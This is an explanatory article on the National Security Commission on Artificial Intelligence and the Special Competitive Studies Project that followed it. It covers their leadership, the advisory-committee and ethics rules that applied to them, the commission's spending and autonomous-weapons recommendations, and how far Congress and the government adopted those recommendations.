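# The Special Competitive Studies Project and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

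## What the commission and the project are

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), hereafter the commission, in August 2018 as a temporary federal body to advise the US President and Congress on artificial intelligence and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as vice chair and Ylli Bajraktari as executive director. The commission published its final report in March 2021 and closed on 1 October of that year. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), hereafter the project, a private non-profit organisation that advises on AI and other new technologies in US competition with China. Schmidt also chairs the project, and his family foundation funds it. Bajraktari is its chief executive, and Work sits on its board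 of advisors.

The overlap extends well beyond the top leaders. Of the 23 staff members with biographies on SCSP's website, 14 had worked for the commission, including its chief of staff, general counsel and head of communications. SCSP also lists four former commissioners among its current and former expert advisors. The project is still active. *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the final report of a task force on jobs that SCSP ran with the chipmaker Nvidia, came out in December 2026.

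| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 August 2018 | President Trump signs the defence law that creates the commission |
| March 2019 | The commission begins work |
| November 2019 | The commission sends Congress an interim report |
| December 2019 | Congress extends the commission's life by a year, to October 2021 |
| 1 June 2020 | A federal court rules that the commission must open its meetings and records |
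| March 2021 | The commission publishes its final report |
| 1 October 2021 | The commission closes |
| 5 October 2021 | Schmidt announces the project |
| September 2022 | The project publishes its first major report and holds a technology summit |
| May 2023 | Schmidt appears before a House committee on China as the project's chair |
| 2024 | The project holds its first AI+ Expo, a public exhibition and conference in Washington |
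| April 2025 | The project holds a biotechnology summit jointly with a later congressional commission |
| December 2026 | The task force with Nvidia publishes its final report |

### Schmidt, Work and Bajraktari

Schmidt joined Google in 2001, was its chief executive until 2011, and then served as executive chairman, first of Google and later of its parent company, Alphabet. He had left that post by December 2018, although a draft biography from that month still gives him the title. EPIC (2020), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington privacy group, obtained the draft and other commission papers by suing the commission. Schmidt remained a director of Alphabet until June 2019, some months into the commission's work, and a technical adviser to the company after that. From 2016 he also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the secretary of defence.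 In 2017 he co-founded Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture, and after the commission closed he joined another congressional commission, on emerging biotechnology.

Work, the commission's vice chair, had argued for military AI well before Congress asked for advice on it. A retired Marine colonel, he was under secretary of the Navy from 2009 to 2013 and deputy secretary of defence, the department's second-ranking post, from 2014 to 2017. As deputy secretary, he championed the "Third Offset", a strategy for countering Chinese and Russian military gains with AI and autonomous systems instead of larger forces. In 2017 he set up Project Maven, which applied machine learning to drone video.

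Bajraktari, the least known of the three, has run both bodies from day to day. According to SCSP, he joined the Defense Department in 2010, worked as country director for Afghanistan and later India, and held several leadership posts under Work. He was also special assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, and chief of staff to H. R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser.

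### How a congressional commission works

Congress created the commission by statute and set out in the same text who would pick its 15 members. According to the commission's press release of March 2019, which EPIC (2020) filed as a court exhibit, the secretaries of defence and commerce appointed members, as did the top Republican and top Democrat on the armed services, commerce and intelligence committees in each chamber. The legislators filled twelve seats and the two secretaries filled the other three. Each legislator could choose freely. Senator Mark Warner first named a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, but then appointed Chris Darby instead, according to the trade publication Inside Defense. Darby ran In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that finds new technology for the CIA.

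The commissioners included executives of four large technology companies that sell computing services to the government: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google's cloud business. Nothing in the law barred them from serving, since advisory commissions exist to bring in people who know things officials do not. Such people may have a stake in the advice they give, a risk Congress has tried to manage with rules on openness and conflicts of interest.

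The openness rules are in the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972. It applies to committees that Congress, the President or an agency sets up or uses to get advice for the executive branch, but exempts those made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. A committee under FACA must announce its meetings in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, hold them in public, and make its working papers available without waiting for a request. Its members must represent a fair balance of views, and a federal official must attend each meeting. Agencies may close a meeting for certain reasons, such as protecting classified material.

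FACA differs from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which agencies hand over existing records on request. The government argued that a body subject to FOIA could not also be subject to FACA. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed, because the two laws define "agency" differently. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", which included the commission. FACA uses an older, narrower definition, which courts read as covering only bodies with substantial independent authority. The commission lacked that authority. It could review, report and recommend, but it could not make binding decisions, and the court found no sign that it could compel testimony. It was therefore an agency under FOIA and an advisory committee under FACA, with the duties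 of both. The court also noted that the law creating the commission exempted another body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from FACA but gave the AI commission no such exemption.

Conflict-of-interest rules depend on employment status. Commissioners were temporary federal employees by statute, and many kept their outside jobs. Since 1962 federal law has had a category for people in this position, the special government employee, whom an agency takes on for no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. Emails that EPIC (2021) published show that the commission had some. Labels over the blacked-out names separate "NSCAI Special Government Employees" from staff and volunteers, but they do not show which commissioners, if any, were in the group.

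A special government employee may keep an outside salary, shares and company directorships. The criminal conflict-of-interest law bars the employee from taking part, personally and substantially, in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect the finances of the employee, a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer. A contract award and a regulation aimed at one industry are both particular matters, but a broad policy that affects a large and varied group of people is not. Much of an advisory commission's work is closer to broad policy. A proposal that the government spend more on AI research, for example, may help an investor in AI companies without triggering the ban. An official can also waive the ban for a member of an advisory committee by certifying in writing that the government's need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. A special government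 employee also may not use inside information for private gain, or represent a company before the government in a dispute or contract that he or she has worked on as an official.

Senior full-time officials file financial disclosure reports that the public can read. Special government employees who expect to work no more than 60 days in a year generally file a confidential report instead. It goes to the agency's ethics officials, and the law bars the agency from publishing it. On this form, they list what they own but not what it is worth. Congress accepted this secrecy because part-time advisers might refuse to serve if they had to publish their holdings. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the ethics officials did their work well. Schmidt's disclosure ran to 38 pages, according to EPIC, and the government withheld all of them.

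### The yearly defence law and the money

Section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019 created the commission. The NDAA is the yearly law that sets defence policy. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act* describes how it passes: the armed services committees of the House and Senate each draft a version, each chamber passes its own, and a conference committee then usually settles the differences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act (H.R. 5515)* (2019), the House passed the 2019 act by 359 votes to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10. The NDAA attracts so many provisions on other subjects partly because it passes by margins like these. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so a proposal that would probably fail as a separate bill has a good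 chance of becoming law as part of it. Many of the commission's own recommendations later took this route.

An NDAA can authorise a programme and set or suggest a level of spending, but the power to spend comes from a separate appropriations act, which different committees write. According to the Library of Congress summary of the 2019 act, which ProPublica reproduces, the act "does not provide budget authority". An appropriations act may give a programme the full authorised amount, part of it, or nothing. Edwards (2018), in *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*, reported that the law would set aside $10 million for the commission in its first year. The commission could spend that money only because Congress also appropriated money to the Defense Department. Anyone who counts how many of the commission's proposals "became law" therefore has to ask which kind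 of law, because a new research programme authorised at a billion dollars has nothing to spend without an appropriation.

### From federal commission to private foundation

In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, a form for the House committee on China, Schmidt (2023) gave his title as chair and described the project as a "501(c)(3) charitable organization", which means a charity exempt from income tax under that section of the tax code. The law treats such a charity as a private foundation unless it can show broad public support or belongs to an excepted group such as churches, schools and hospitals. A private foundation is typically funded by one donor or family. The project is a subsidiary of such a foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation.

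The simplest difference between the project and the commission is funding. Congress paid for the commission, could have refused to, and set its end date. A foundation can continue as long as its donor or endowment allows, and it can change its subject without anyone's permission.

The commission and the project are subject to different disclosure rules. A private foundation must file a yearly public tax return listing its grants, its investments, its officers' pay and the names of its large donors, which an ordinary public charity can withhold. The return covers the foundation's holdings but not the personal investments of the person who funds it. FOIA does not apply to private foundations. FACA can reach a private group only if the President or an agency establishes or "utilises" it for advice, and the Supreme Court read that word narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989).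 The project can therefore meet in private and withhold its drafts while still sending its conclusions to Congress and the White House. Working for the project does not make anyone a federal employee, so the rules for special government employees do not cover the work.

The law imposes tax penalties on most deals between a private foundation and its main donors or managers, such as loans and property sales, and on a foundation's spending to influence legislation. The lobbying rule has exceptions for nonpartisan analysis and for advice that a congressional committee requests in writing, which leave plenty of room for policy reports. The rule on deals offers little guidance on whether a foundation's advice might raise the value of its donor's investments, which is the question critics ask about Schmidt. A foundation answers to its own board, the Internal Revenue Service and state attorneys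 general, but none of them is responsible for judging whether its policy advice is disinterested.

The project's current programmes include a Robotics Commission, a Quantum Commission and a Fusion Commission. Despite their names, these are private panels that Congress did not create.

### Artificial general intelligence and export controls

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some definitions require human-level results across a wide range of tasks, some require the ability to learn an unfamiliar job, and some require better performance than people at most paid work. Whether a forecast of AGI's arrival is right can depend on which definition is used.

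Export controls are rules that require a licence to sell or supply certain goods, software or services abroad. The US Commerce Department runs the system for items with both civilian and military uses, and since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls can also cover goods that a foreign company makes outside the United States using American technology.

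## 2018 to 2021: what the commission recommended

### The mandate and the members

Section 1051 of the 2019 defence law required the commission to advise on advancing AI, machine learning and "associated technologies" for national security. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, the law also listed subjects to examine, including national competitiveness, investment in research, workforce and training, the risks of military use, ethics and data standards. Advice on schools, visas and chip factories therefore fell within the commission's remit.

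The law defined AI loosely, offering five definitions, as C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* pointed out at the time. It also asked for a first report by February 2019, but the commission missed that deadline because it did not start work until March.

Four of the 15 commissioners came from large technology companies: Catz from Oracle, Jassy from Amazon (which he took over in 2021), Horvitz from Microsoft and Moore from Google. Darby and Gilman Louie had both led the investment firm In-Q-Tel. Jason Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' research arm, and Katharina McFarland had been a senior acquisition official at the Pentagon. Steve Chien, Kenneth Ford and William Mark came from research institutes. José-Marie Griffiths was a university president, and Mignon Clyburn was a former member of the Federal Communications Commission. The other two commissioners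 were Schmidt and Work.

### From interim report to final report

The interim report of November 2019 set out principles and a diagnosis but made few proposals. A law-firm summary that Andrea Fraser-Reid co-wrote lists the report's subjects as foreign threats, government use of AI, the link between AI and economic strength, and ethics. According to Tadjdeh (2019), Work told reporters that the commissioners were not yet ready to make final recommendations, propose major reorganisations or pick investment priorities.

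That caution lasted about four months. In March 2020 the commission sent Congress NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), which covered research money, military adoption, the workforce, hardware and 5G networks, cooperation with allies, and ethics. A second memorandum followed in the summer, along with special papers on the COVID-19 pandemic. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*, sent in October, had more than 240 pages before its appendices, including over 50 on training and recruiting people. In the preface to the final report, the commissioners explained why they published so often, writing that AI was changing too fast for them to hold everything back for a single document at the end.

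The commissioners also kept in close touch with the legislators who had created the commission. According to a U.S. House hearing transcript, the chair welcomed four commissioners and described the commission as "created by this committee".

The commission published a full draft for comment in January 2021 and approved the 756-page final text on 1 March. Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) reported that the vote was unanimous, but VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* noted that Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. In chapter 2 the commission urged the Pentagon to build a common digital infrastructure and proposed a $100 million fund for commercial AI products. In chapter 11 it asked the government to give researchers access to cloud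 computing. Google and Microsoft sell such products and services. The abstentions came at the final vote, after two years of drafting, so they do not show who had shaped the text.

### The argument for acting

The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* argued that a machine able to perceive, judge and act faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field. The commissioners believed that people alone could not keep up with AI-driven cyberattacks, disinformation, drone swarms or missiles, so the United States would need AI to defend itself against AI. They also expected the technology to spread well beyond the great powers, because much of it is open-source and works with cheap commercial drones.

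NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, the report's third chapter, describes how AI would change fighting. At present, data from a sensor usually passes through several people before it reaches the ship, aircraft or gun that can fire. AI could automate some of those steps. Later it could connect many sensors and weapons in a web that sends information to people and machines at the same time. Advantage would then depend on data, algorithms and networks, but the commission thought the Pentagon still saw war as a contest between massed forces and large weapons platforms.

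Much of this was forecast, and the commissioners acknowledged that adversaries had so far made only limited use of AI in attacks, which they called the tip of the iceberg. Their argument therefore depended on how fast the technology would improve and on whether defenders who waited for clearer evidence could still catch up. Schmidt and Work addressed the second point in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* with an old argument from Henry Kissinger, that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least and have often lost it by the time they know enough.

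The commission set its deadline with China in mind. Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". The report's ninth chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, gives the evidence. Chinese companies had made leading advances in language processing and face recognition and were building 5G networks around the world, and Chinese researchers published a large body of respected papers. The Chinese government also had AI plans for its ministries, universities and companies, while the US government had a collection of separate programmes. The commissioners reported that the main indexes of AI progress generally put the United States ahead, but they judged that the gap was closing quickly and that China had a reasonable chance of taking the lead within ten years.

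"Peer" was thus a judgment about particular fields and the direction of change, not a claim that China had drawn level overall. The commissioners also wrote that China's progress worried them on security grounds only because a single-party authoritarian government hostile to American interests ruled the country. They pointed to that government's use of AI for surveillance and repression at home and, increasingly, abroad.

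The commission proposed "targeted disentanglement" from China in a few sectors that matter to security, rather than cutting all ties. American and Chinese researchers, investors and suppliers depended on one another, often to mutual benefit, and a sudden break would hurt Americans. The commission also proposed a regular high-level dialogue on science and technology, in which the two countries would look for ways to work together on problems such as climate change and natural disasters.

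The commission wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, because the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade if they did not adopt AI faster. In an AI-ready military, service members would have basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The Pentagon would have to train staff, change how it bought software, and give up some weapons poorly suited to AI-enabled warfare. It would also have to design a common network for all the services by the end of 2021.

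This definition is demanding but vague. It describes a condition without setting a threshold for meeting it, and the commission left the Pentagon to write its own performance goals, also by the end of 2021. Without such goals, nobody could say in 2025 whether the department had met the target.

Finally, the commission argued for public funding. Schmidt and Work worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the largest breakthroughs as the cost of computing power and data soared. Universities were losing professors and graduate students to industry. Companies were also unlikely to pay enough for some of the research the country needed, such as methods for testing AI systems and protecting personal data. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) lists many of these neglected areas, including research "toward more general AI", meaning systems that can learn without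 supervision, use common sense and carry knowledge from one task to another.

Schmidt and Work expected critics to call this industrial policy, meaning the use of public money to steer private industry. They cited a precedent from 1956, when President Eisenhower, a fiscal conservative, agreed with a Democratic Congress to spend $10 billion on interstate highways (about $96 billion in 2021 dollars). The commission said it wanted to restore a balance between government, companies and universities, and denied that it wanted a state-directed economy, a five-year plan or anything like China's fusion of civilian and military industry. Federal spending on research of all kinds had fallen from a peak of more than 2% of gross domestic product to 0.7% in 2018.

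The highway comparison shows that Congress had once been willing to spend on this scale, but it is weaker evidence that the main problem was a lack of money. Schmidt and Work named the shortage of skilled people as the greatest obstacle to the government's use of AI, and a larger research budget eases that shortage only slowly.

### The proposals and their cost

The commission gave dollar amounts for most of its proposals. The amounts below come from the *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix to its final report, and the commissioners described all of them as initial estimates. The semiconductor figure is the sum of six entries.

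| Proposal | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI research outside defence | $2 billion in 2022, doubling yearly to $32 billion in 2026 |
| AI research in the Defense Department | $8 billion a year |
| National Technology Foundation | $1 billion in 2022, rising to $20 billion in 2026 |
| Semiconductor factories and research | $34 billion in total |
| New National Defense Education Act | $8.2 billion, once |
| Additional AI research institutes | $600 million over three years |
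| Digital Service Academy | $40 million to start |
| Officials responsible for AI safeguards, with staff | $21.5 million a year |
| National Digital Reserve Corps | $16 million a year |
| Technology Competitiveness Council | $2 million a year |

The largest increase was for AI research outside defence. From a baseline of roughly $1 billion in fiscal year 2020, the commission proposed spending $2 billion in 2022 and doubling that each year to reach $32 billion in 2026, for a five-year total of $62 billion. The plan skipped 2021, for which the Trump administration had asked for $1.5 billion. By 2026, AI would receive almost as much federal research money as medicine and biology, according to MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding*, an account of the draft.

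Schmidt and Work gave a different figure in their letter, $40 billion, which they called a modest down payment. It most likely combines the $32 billion for civilian research in 2026 with the $8 billion a year for defence research, which would make it the yearly rate of spending at the end of the plan. It cannot be the five-year total, because civilian research alone would cost more. The appendix gives $8 billion a year for defence from 2022, whereas the American Institute of Physics (AIP) described it as a level to reach by 2025. Schmidt and Work also expected "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years", including spending on digital infrastructure and other needs.

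Growth this fast would have been difficult even with full funding, because agencies need staff to choose projects and laboratories need researchers to carry them out. The commission expected the same problem with chip research and advised that budgets rise only as fast as institutions could absorb them, but it did not attach that condition to the doubling of AI research funding. Federal spending on civilian AI research was about $3.3 billion in 2025, a fifth of the target for that year, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*.

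Some of the new money would go through a National Technology Foundation, so the foundation's budget and the AI research budget overlap. The commission designed the foundation as a sister agency to the National Science Foundation, which mainly supports basic research. The new agency would pay for the engineering, testing and early commercial development of ideas that already worked in the laboratory. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) already did this for military technology, and the commission saw no civilian equivalent. The commission also asked Congress to raise federal research spending in all fields to at least 1% of GDP, which it thought would take increases of about $15 billion a year for five years.

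The commission proposed a Digital Service Academy that would train government technologists as seriously as the country trains military officers. A reserve corps would bring in experts from companies and universities, and a Digital Corps, modelled on the Army Medical Corps, would organise the technologists the government already employed. For schools and universities, the commission's model was the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which Congress passed after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. NSCAI's *The Talent Competition* (2021) credits that law with greatly increasing the number of Americans with degrees, and proposes a second such law for digital skills.

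A new education law would take years to produce AI researchers, so the commission also turned to immigration. Many people who earn advanced computing degrees at American universities come from abroad and need a visa to stay. The commission proposed green cards, or permanent residence, for everyone who earns a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an accredited American university. It also wanted to make it easier for skilled immigrants to change jobs. But it asked for stricter visa vetting to prevent research partnerships that might pass technology to rivals. The commissioners listed the conflict between keeping research open and guarding it among the hard choices a national strategy would have to settle.

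Semiconductors worried the commission more than any other physical resource. The United States no longer made the most advanced chips, and a single plant, 110 miles across the sea from China, produced the vast majority of them. A recent shortage had already cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion, and a blockade would do far more damage. The commission therefore proposed $15 billion in grants for factories, averaging $3 billion each, and a further $19 billion for research, packaging and a national technology centre. The total is close to the "perhaps $35 billion" in Schmidt and Work's letter. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China. To help slow China's progress, it also asked the government to coordinate export controls on chip-making equipment with allies, more than a year before the American controls of October 2022.

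The commission found that nobody in the White House was responsible for coordinating technology policy. The National Security Council dealt with security, the National Economic Council with the economy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy with research. When their advice conflicted, only the president and vice president could reconcile it. The commission proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president and run day to day by a new presidential assistant. The council would write a national technology strategy and link it to the budget. It would join the three existing bodies, which already competed for the president's attention, rather than replace them.

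### Autonomous weapons

In the report's fourth chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission opposed a global ban on AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. It argued that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if their makers design and test them properly and a human commander or operator authorises their use. It judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure that weapons were safe and lawful, and found little evidence that rivals had equally rigorous procedures.

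The commission argued that once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete the remaining steps alone and the person is still accountable. A weapon that stays for a long time in a city, where conditions change quickly, may need fresh approval more often than one operating underwater or in space. The commission said that requiring approval at each step could do harm, because commanders might turn to unguided weapons that kill more civilians. It also saw a possible humanitarian benefit. A study of the war in Afghanistan had found that mistaken identification caused about half of the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians, and better target recognition might reduce that share.

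Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* questioned this reasoning. An autonomous weapon, as the US government and the Red Cross generally use the term, selects and strikes targets without human intervention, so its user does not choose a specific target. That makes it inherently unpredictable, with or without AI, and the article faulted the commission for not examining more closely what this means for civilians and international law. The disagreement is about whether approving a category of targets is a sufficient decision about each target the weapon later hits. The commission's answer, more frequent approval in less predictable places, reduces the problem but works only if commanders can tell in advance how unpredictable a place will be.

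The commission gave three main reasons for opposing a treaty to ban autonomous weapons. Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance, because autonomy depends on software and no state would let foreign inspectors read its weapons' code. And a ban would mainly restrain countries that keep their promises, because commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". The commissioners noted that no country with a mutual defence agreement with the United States had backed a ban by March 2021, and warned that a split among allies would make it harder for their forces to fight together.

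The point about verification is the strongest of these, since it doesn't depend on Russian or Chinese intentions. The comparison with rivals has less evidence behind it. Russia and China had published nothing like the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. But the commission described the rivals' processes, if they existed, as secret. It did have some direct evidence, such as Russia's use of poorly performing robotic vehicles in Syria and a Chinese manufacturer's claim that its exported drone could carry out lethal strikes autonomously.

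The commission did want a firm limit on AI's role in the use of nuclear weapons. It asked the United States to declare publicly that only human beings may authorise their use, which was already American policy, and to press Russia and China to do the same. Nobody could verify these promises either, but the commission argued that they could still help, because a country that believes its rivals keep humans in control has less reason to automate its own launch decisions. Unlike a ban on autonomous weapons, the declaration would not require the United States to give up anything it wanted to keep. AI could still assist with early warning and help filter out false alarms.

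The rest of the chapter deals with accidents. AI could speed up fighting so much that leaders had too little time to contain it, and two systems could interact in ways that neither side had tested. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* singled out this concern in the commission's report, which otherwise favoured rapid adoption. The commission recommended talks with Russia and China on AI in crises, and suggested an agreement on the behaviour of autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It also wanted common standards with allies, and research on how to verify future limits and keep autonomous weapons from spreading. It suggested that weapons could produce records for inspectors to spot-check after a suspected violation. The commission did not rule out binding limits on particular technologies if such verification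 methods worked.

### Testing and civil liberties

The commission's views on testing are harder to reconcile with confidence in the Pentagon's procedures. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* described current AI as often brittle near the limits of its competence, which were hard to predict. It said the systems could carry unwanted bias and were open to attack, and that people made matters worse by trusting machines too much in some settings and too little in others. According to the paper, traditional testing could not give adequate assurance, and the government would need "an entirely new type" of testing.

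The report therefore states in chapter 4 that existing procedures could ensure reliable autonomous weapons, and in chapter 7 that the necessary tests did not yet exist. The commissioners partly addressed this inconsistency by referring readers of chapter 4 to the testing proposals. Chapter 4 can also be read as a statement about process, meaning that the Pentagon has rules that would stop an unsafe weapon. But such rules work only as well as the tests behind them, and the 2025 target left about four years to invent those tests and put them into use.

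The commission recommended continuous testing throughout an AI system's life and more research on how to do it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement, would supply standards and metrics. Each department and agency critical to national security would appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI, which only the Defense Department had at the time. Agencies would also monitor systems in use and give people a way to report irresponsible development. The commission argued that reliability was both a moral duty and a condition for adoption, because commanders would not use AI that often failed and Congress would not pay for it.

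NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values* also addresses public trust, here in the use of AI by intelligence, border and law enforcement agencies. The commissioners explained that AI can assemble scattered records into a detailed picture of a person's movements and habits, and that private companies hold much of the data. They recognised that bias in such systems can harm some groups more than others, and that face recognition and similar techniques "may be outpacing rules for their proper use". They chose not to specify every limit on that use. They recommended better auditing tools, more public information about how agencies use AI, tests for privacy and fairness, stronger oversight, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The last matters because any agency that uses such a system accepts that it will wrongly flag some people.

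None of these steps would forbid a particular use. A temporary task force on AI and civil liberties would do much of the harder work. Some commissioners and members of the government's privacy oversight board jointly promoted the task force in *Caution ahead*, published in The Hill.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, thought this was not enough. In a letter on the draft report, CAIDP (2021) welcomed the frequent references to democratic values and endorsed the call to promote human rights abroad. But it noted that the United States was the only democracy without a comprehensive federal privacy law, and that the commission had opened up its own work only after a lawsuit. In the final report, the commission called for attention to data security in national data protection legislation, but mainly as a defence against foreign governments that collect information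 on Americans. The commission replied to the criticism about openness in its preface, saying it had streamed five public meetings and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment.

### Writing the law in advance

The commission drafted legislation to accompany its recommendations, which was unusual for an advisory commission, though the Cyberspace Solarium Commission also did so. Its March and October 2020 recommendations both included an appendix of legislative language. The final report came with draft bills, action plans for 15 of its 16 chapters, and a draft order, ready for the president to sign, that would create the Technology Competitiveness Council.

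The commission drafted legislative text that specified which agency would act, by what date, with what powers and at what cost. A recommendation that the government should "do more" on AI skills would have left committee staff to work out those details. The commission's funding appendix includes items as small as $150,000, for the administrative costs of a proposed international AI research centre, and names the agency that would receive the money. Staff who liked an idea could place the text in the next NDAA and edit it from there. The commission also published in instalments, so it could have proposals ready while the armed services committees were still writing that year's bill.

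Those who write the first draft of a bill also influence the result, because they choose the definitions and the agency in charge, and legislators who are short of time often change only what they object to. In NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari wrote that members of Congress and their staff had worked closely with the commission throughout. The drafts therefore reflected some of what legislators wanted as well as what the commissioners wanted, and the published texts do not separate the two.

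By the time the final report appeared, Congress had already put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defence law for 2021, a former commission spokesperson told The Batch for *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. The commissioners planned to spend their remaining seven months helping the president and Congress carry out the rest.

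## 2020 to 2026: what Congress and the government carried out

The commission chose the yearly defence law as its main route into policy. In June 2020 Schmidt and other commissioners were meeting senators, representatives and their staff to help with that year's bill, MeriTalk reported. Schmidt later explained the choice at an event the project held with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. In FDD's transcript, *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), he recalls asking a friend with a doctorate on commissions how they go wrong. The friend said most fail, because everyone admires the report and then nothing happens.

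### Counting the recommendations

Published figures for the commission's success range from a fifth to two-thirds, largely because they count different things. Tara Rigler, the former spokesperson, counted 19 recommendations in a single law, the defence law for 2021. Her examples in The Batch include testing recruits' computational thinking and training personnel departments to find AI talent. Her total counts a test for recruits the same as a national research programme, and it does not show how much of each proposal the law kept.

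The same newsletter, citing Wired, reported that the commission's recommendations had entered more than 190 laws in 2021. That cannot be right, because fewer than 190 laws were enacted that year. The defence law for 2022, which President Biden signed on 27 December 2021, was only the 81st law of a Congress that had opened that January (Public Law 117-81). Adding the few dozen laws left over from the previous Congress still gives a total below 190, and most laws in any year have nothing to do with AI. The number more likely refers to separate provisions, or to proposals in bills that were still pending.

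In June 2023, Schmidt estimated that "something like two-thirds" of the legislation drafted by the commission's staff had become part of the NDAA. That legislation covered only some of the commission's recommendations.

A much lower figure, about 20% implemented by December 2024, circulates online with two citations. One, *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022), by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), describes a single law and contains no such count. The other is a House task force's report on AI from December 2024, so the percentage may have started there as an estimate. Nobody can check it without a list of the recommendations and a definition of "implemented". This figure and Schmidt's estimate could both be right, since a large share of the draft bills could have passed while most of the wider programme was not carried out.

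The Cyberspace Solarium Commission was a similar body for cybersecurity, and its successor, CSC 2.0, does publish such a rule. FDD (2025) counts a recommendation as implemented once it appears in a law, an executive order or some other definitive action. By that rule, CSC 2.0 (2025) rated about 35% of the original 82 recommendations as implemented, down from 48% a year earlier. Nearly a quarter of the recommendations once rated as implemented had lost that status. A tally of laws passed, like Rigler's, cannot show such losses.

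Section 247 of the defence law for 2022 required the secretary of defence to say whether the department would carry out each of the AI commission's recommendations, and to give a plan if so or a justification if not. The requirement lasted only through fiscal year 2023 and did not cover other departments.

### Eight proposals

There is no reliable total, so what happened to individual proposals is better evidence. In the table, "dropped" means that neither Congress nor a president put the proposal into effect.

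| Proposal | Law or order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative | Defence law for 2021, 1 January 2021 | Adopted |
| Higher standing for the Pentagon's AI office | Defence law for 2021; new office in 2022 | Adopted, partly reversed in August 2025 |
| National AI computing resource for researchers | Defence law for 2021 (task force only); pilot in January 2024 | Partly adopted |
| Semiconductor subsidies | CHIPS and Science Act, 9 August 2022 | Adopted |
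| Digital Service Academy | None; a scholarship scheme in the defence law for 2023 | Dropped |
| Green cards for science and engineering doctorates | None; the House passed a version in February 2022 | Dropped |
| Export controls on chip-making equipment | Commerce Department rules, 7 October 2022 | Adopted |
| Technology Competitiveness Council | None | Dropped |

The National AI Initiative coordinates AI research across civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence agencies. Congress created it in the defence law for 2021, which it passed over President Trump's veto. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) lists its parts as a White House office that serves as the point of contact, a committee of agencies that writes a strategic plan, and a committee of outside advisers. The White House opened the office on 12 January 2021,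 eleven days after the law passed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *National Defense Authorization Act Propels National Strategy on AI Development* (2021). Agencies were still reporting their AI budgets under the law in May 2026, in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a yearly document from the programme that coordinates federal computing research.

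Funding fell further short of the commission's recommendations than organizational changes did. The commission had sought $600 million over three years for additional AI research institutes. According to NITRD figures, all the institutes led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), old and new, received $118.5 million in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, and the president requested $72.3 million for 2025. These amounts total about $260 million, less than half of what the commission sought for the new institutes alone.

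**The Pentagon's AI office.** Under the 2021 law, the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center reported to the deputy secretary of defence instead of the chief information officer. In 2022 the department merged the centre with its data and software teams to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The new office reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department placed it under the head of research and engineering.

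The law also allowed the secretary to set up a steering committee of senior officials on emerging technology, with an end date of October 2024. The defence law for 2026 requires a new AI Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts this among nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 law.

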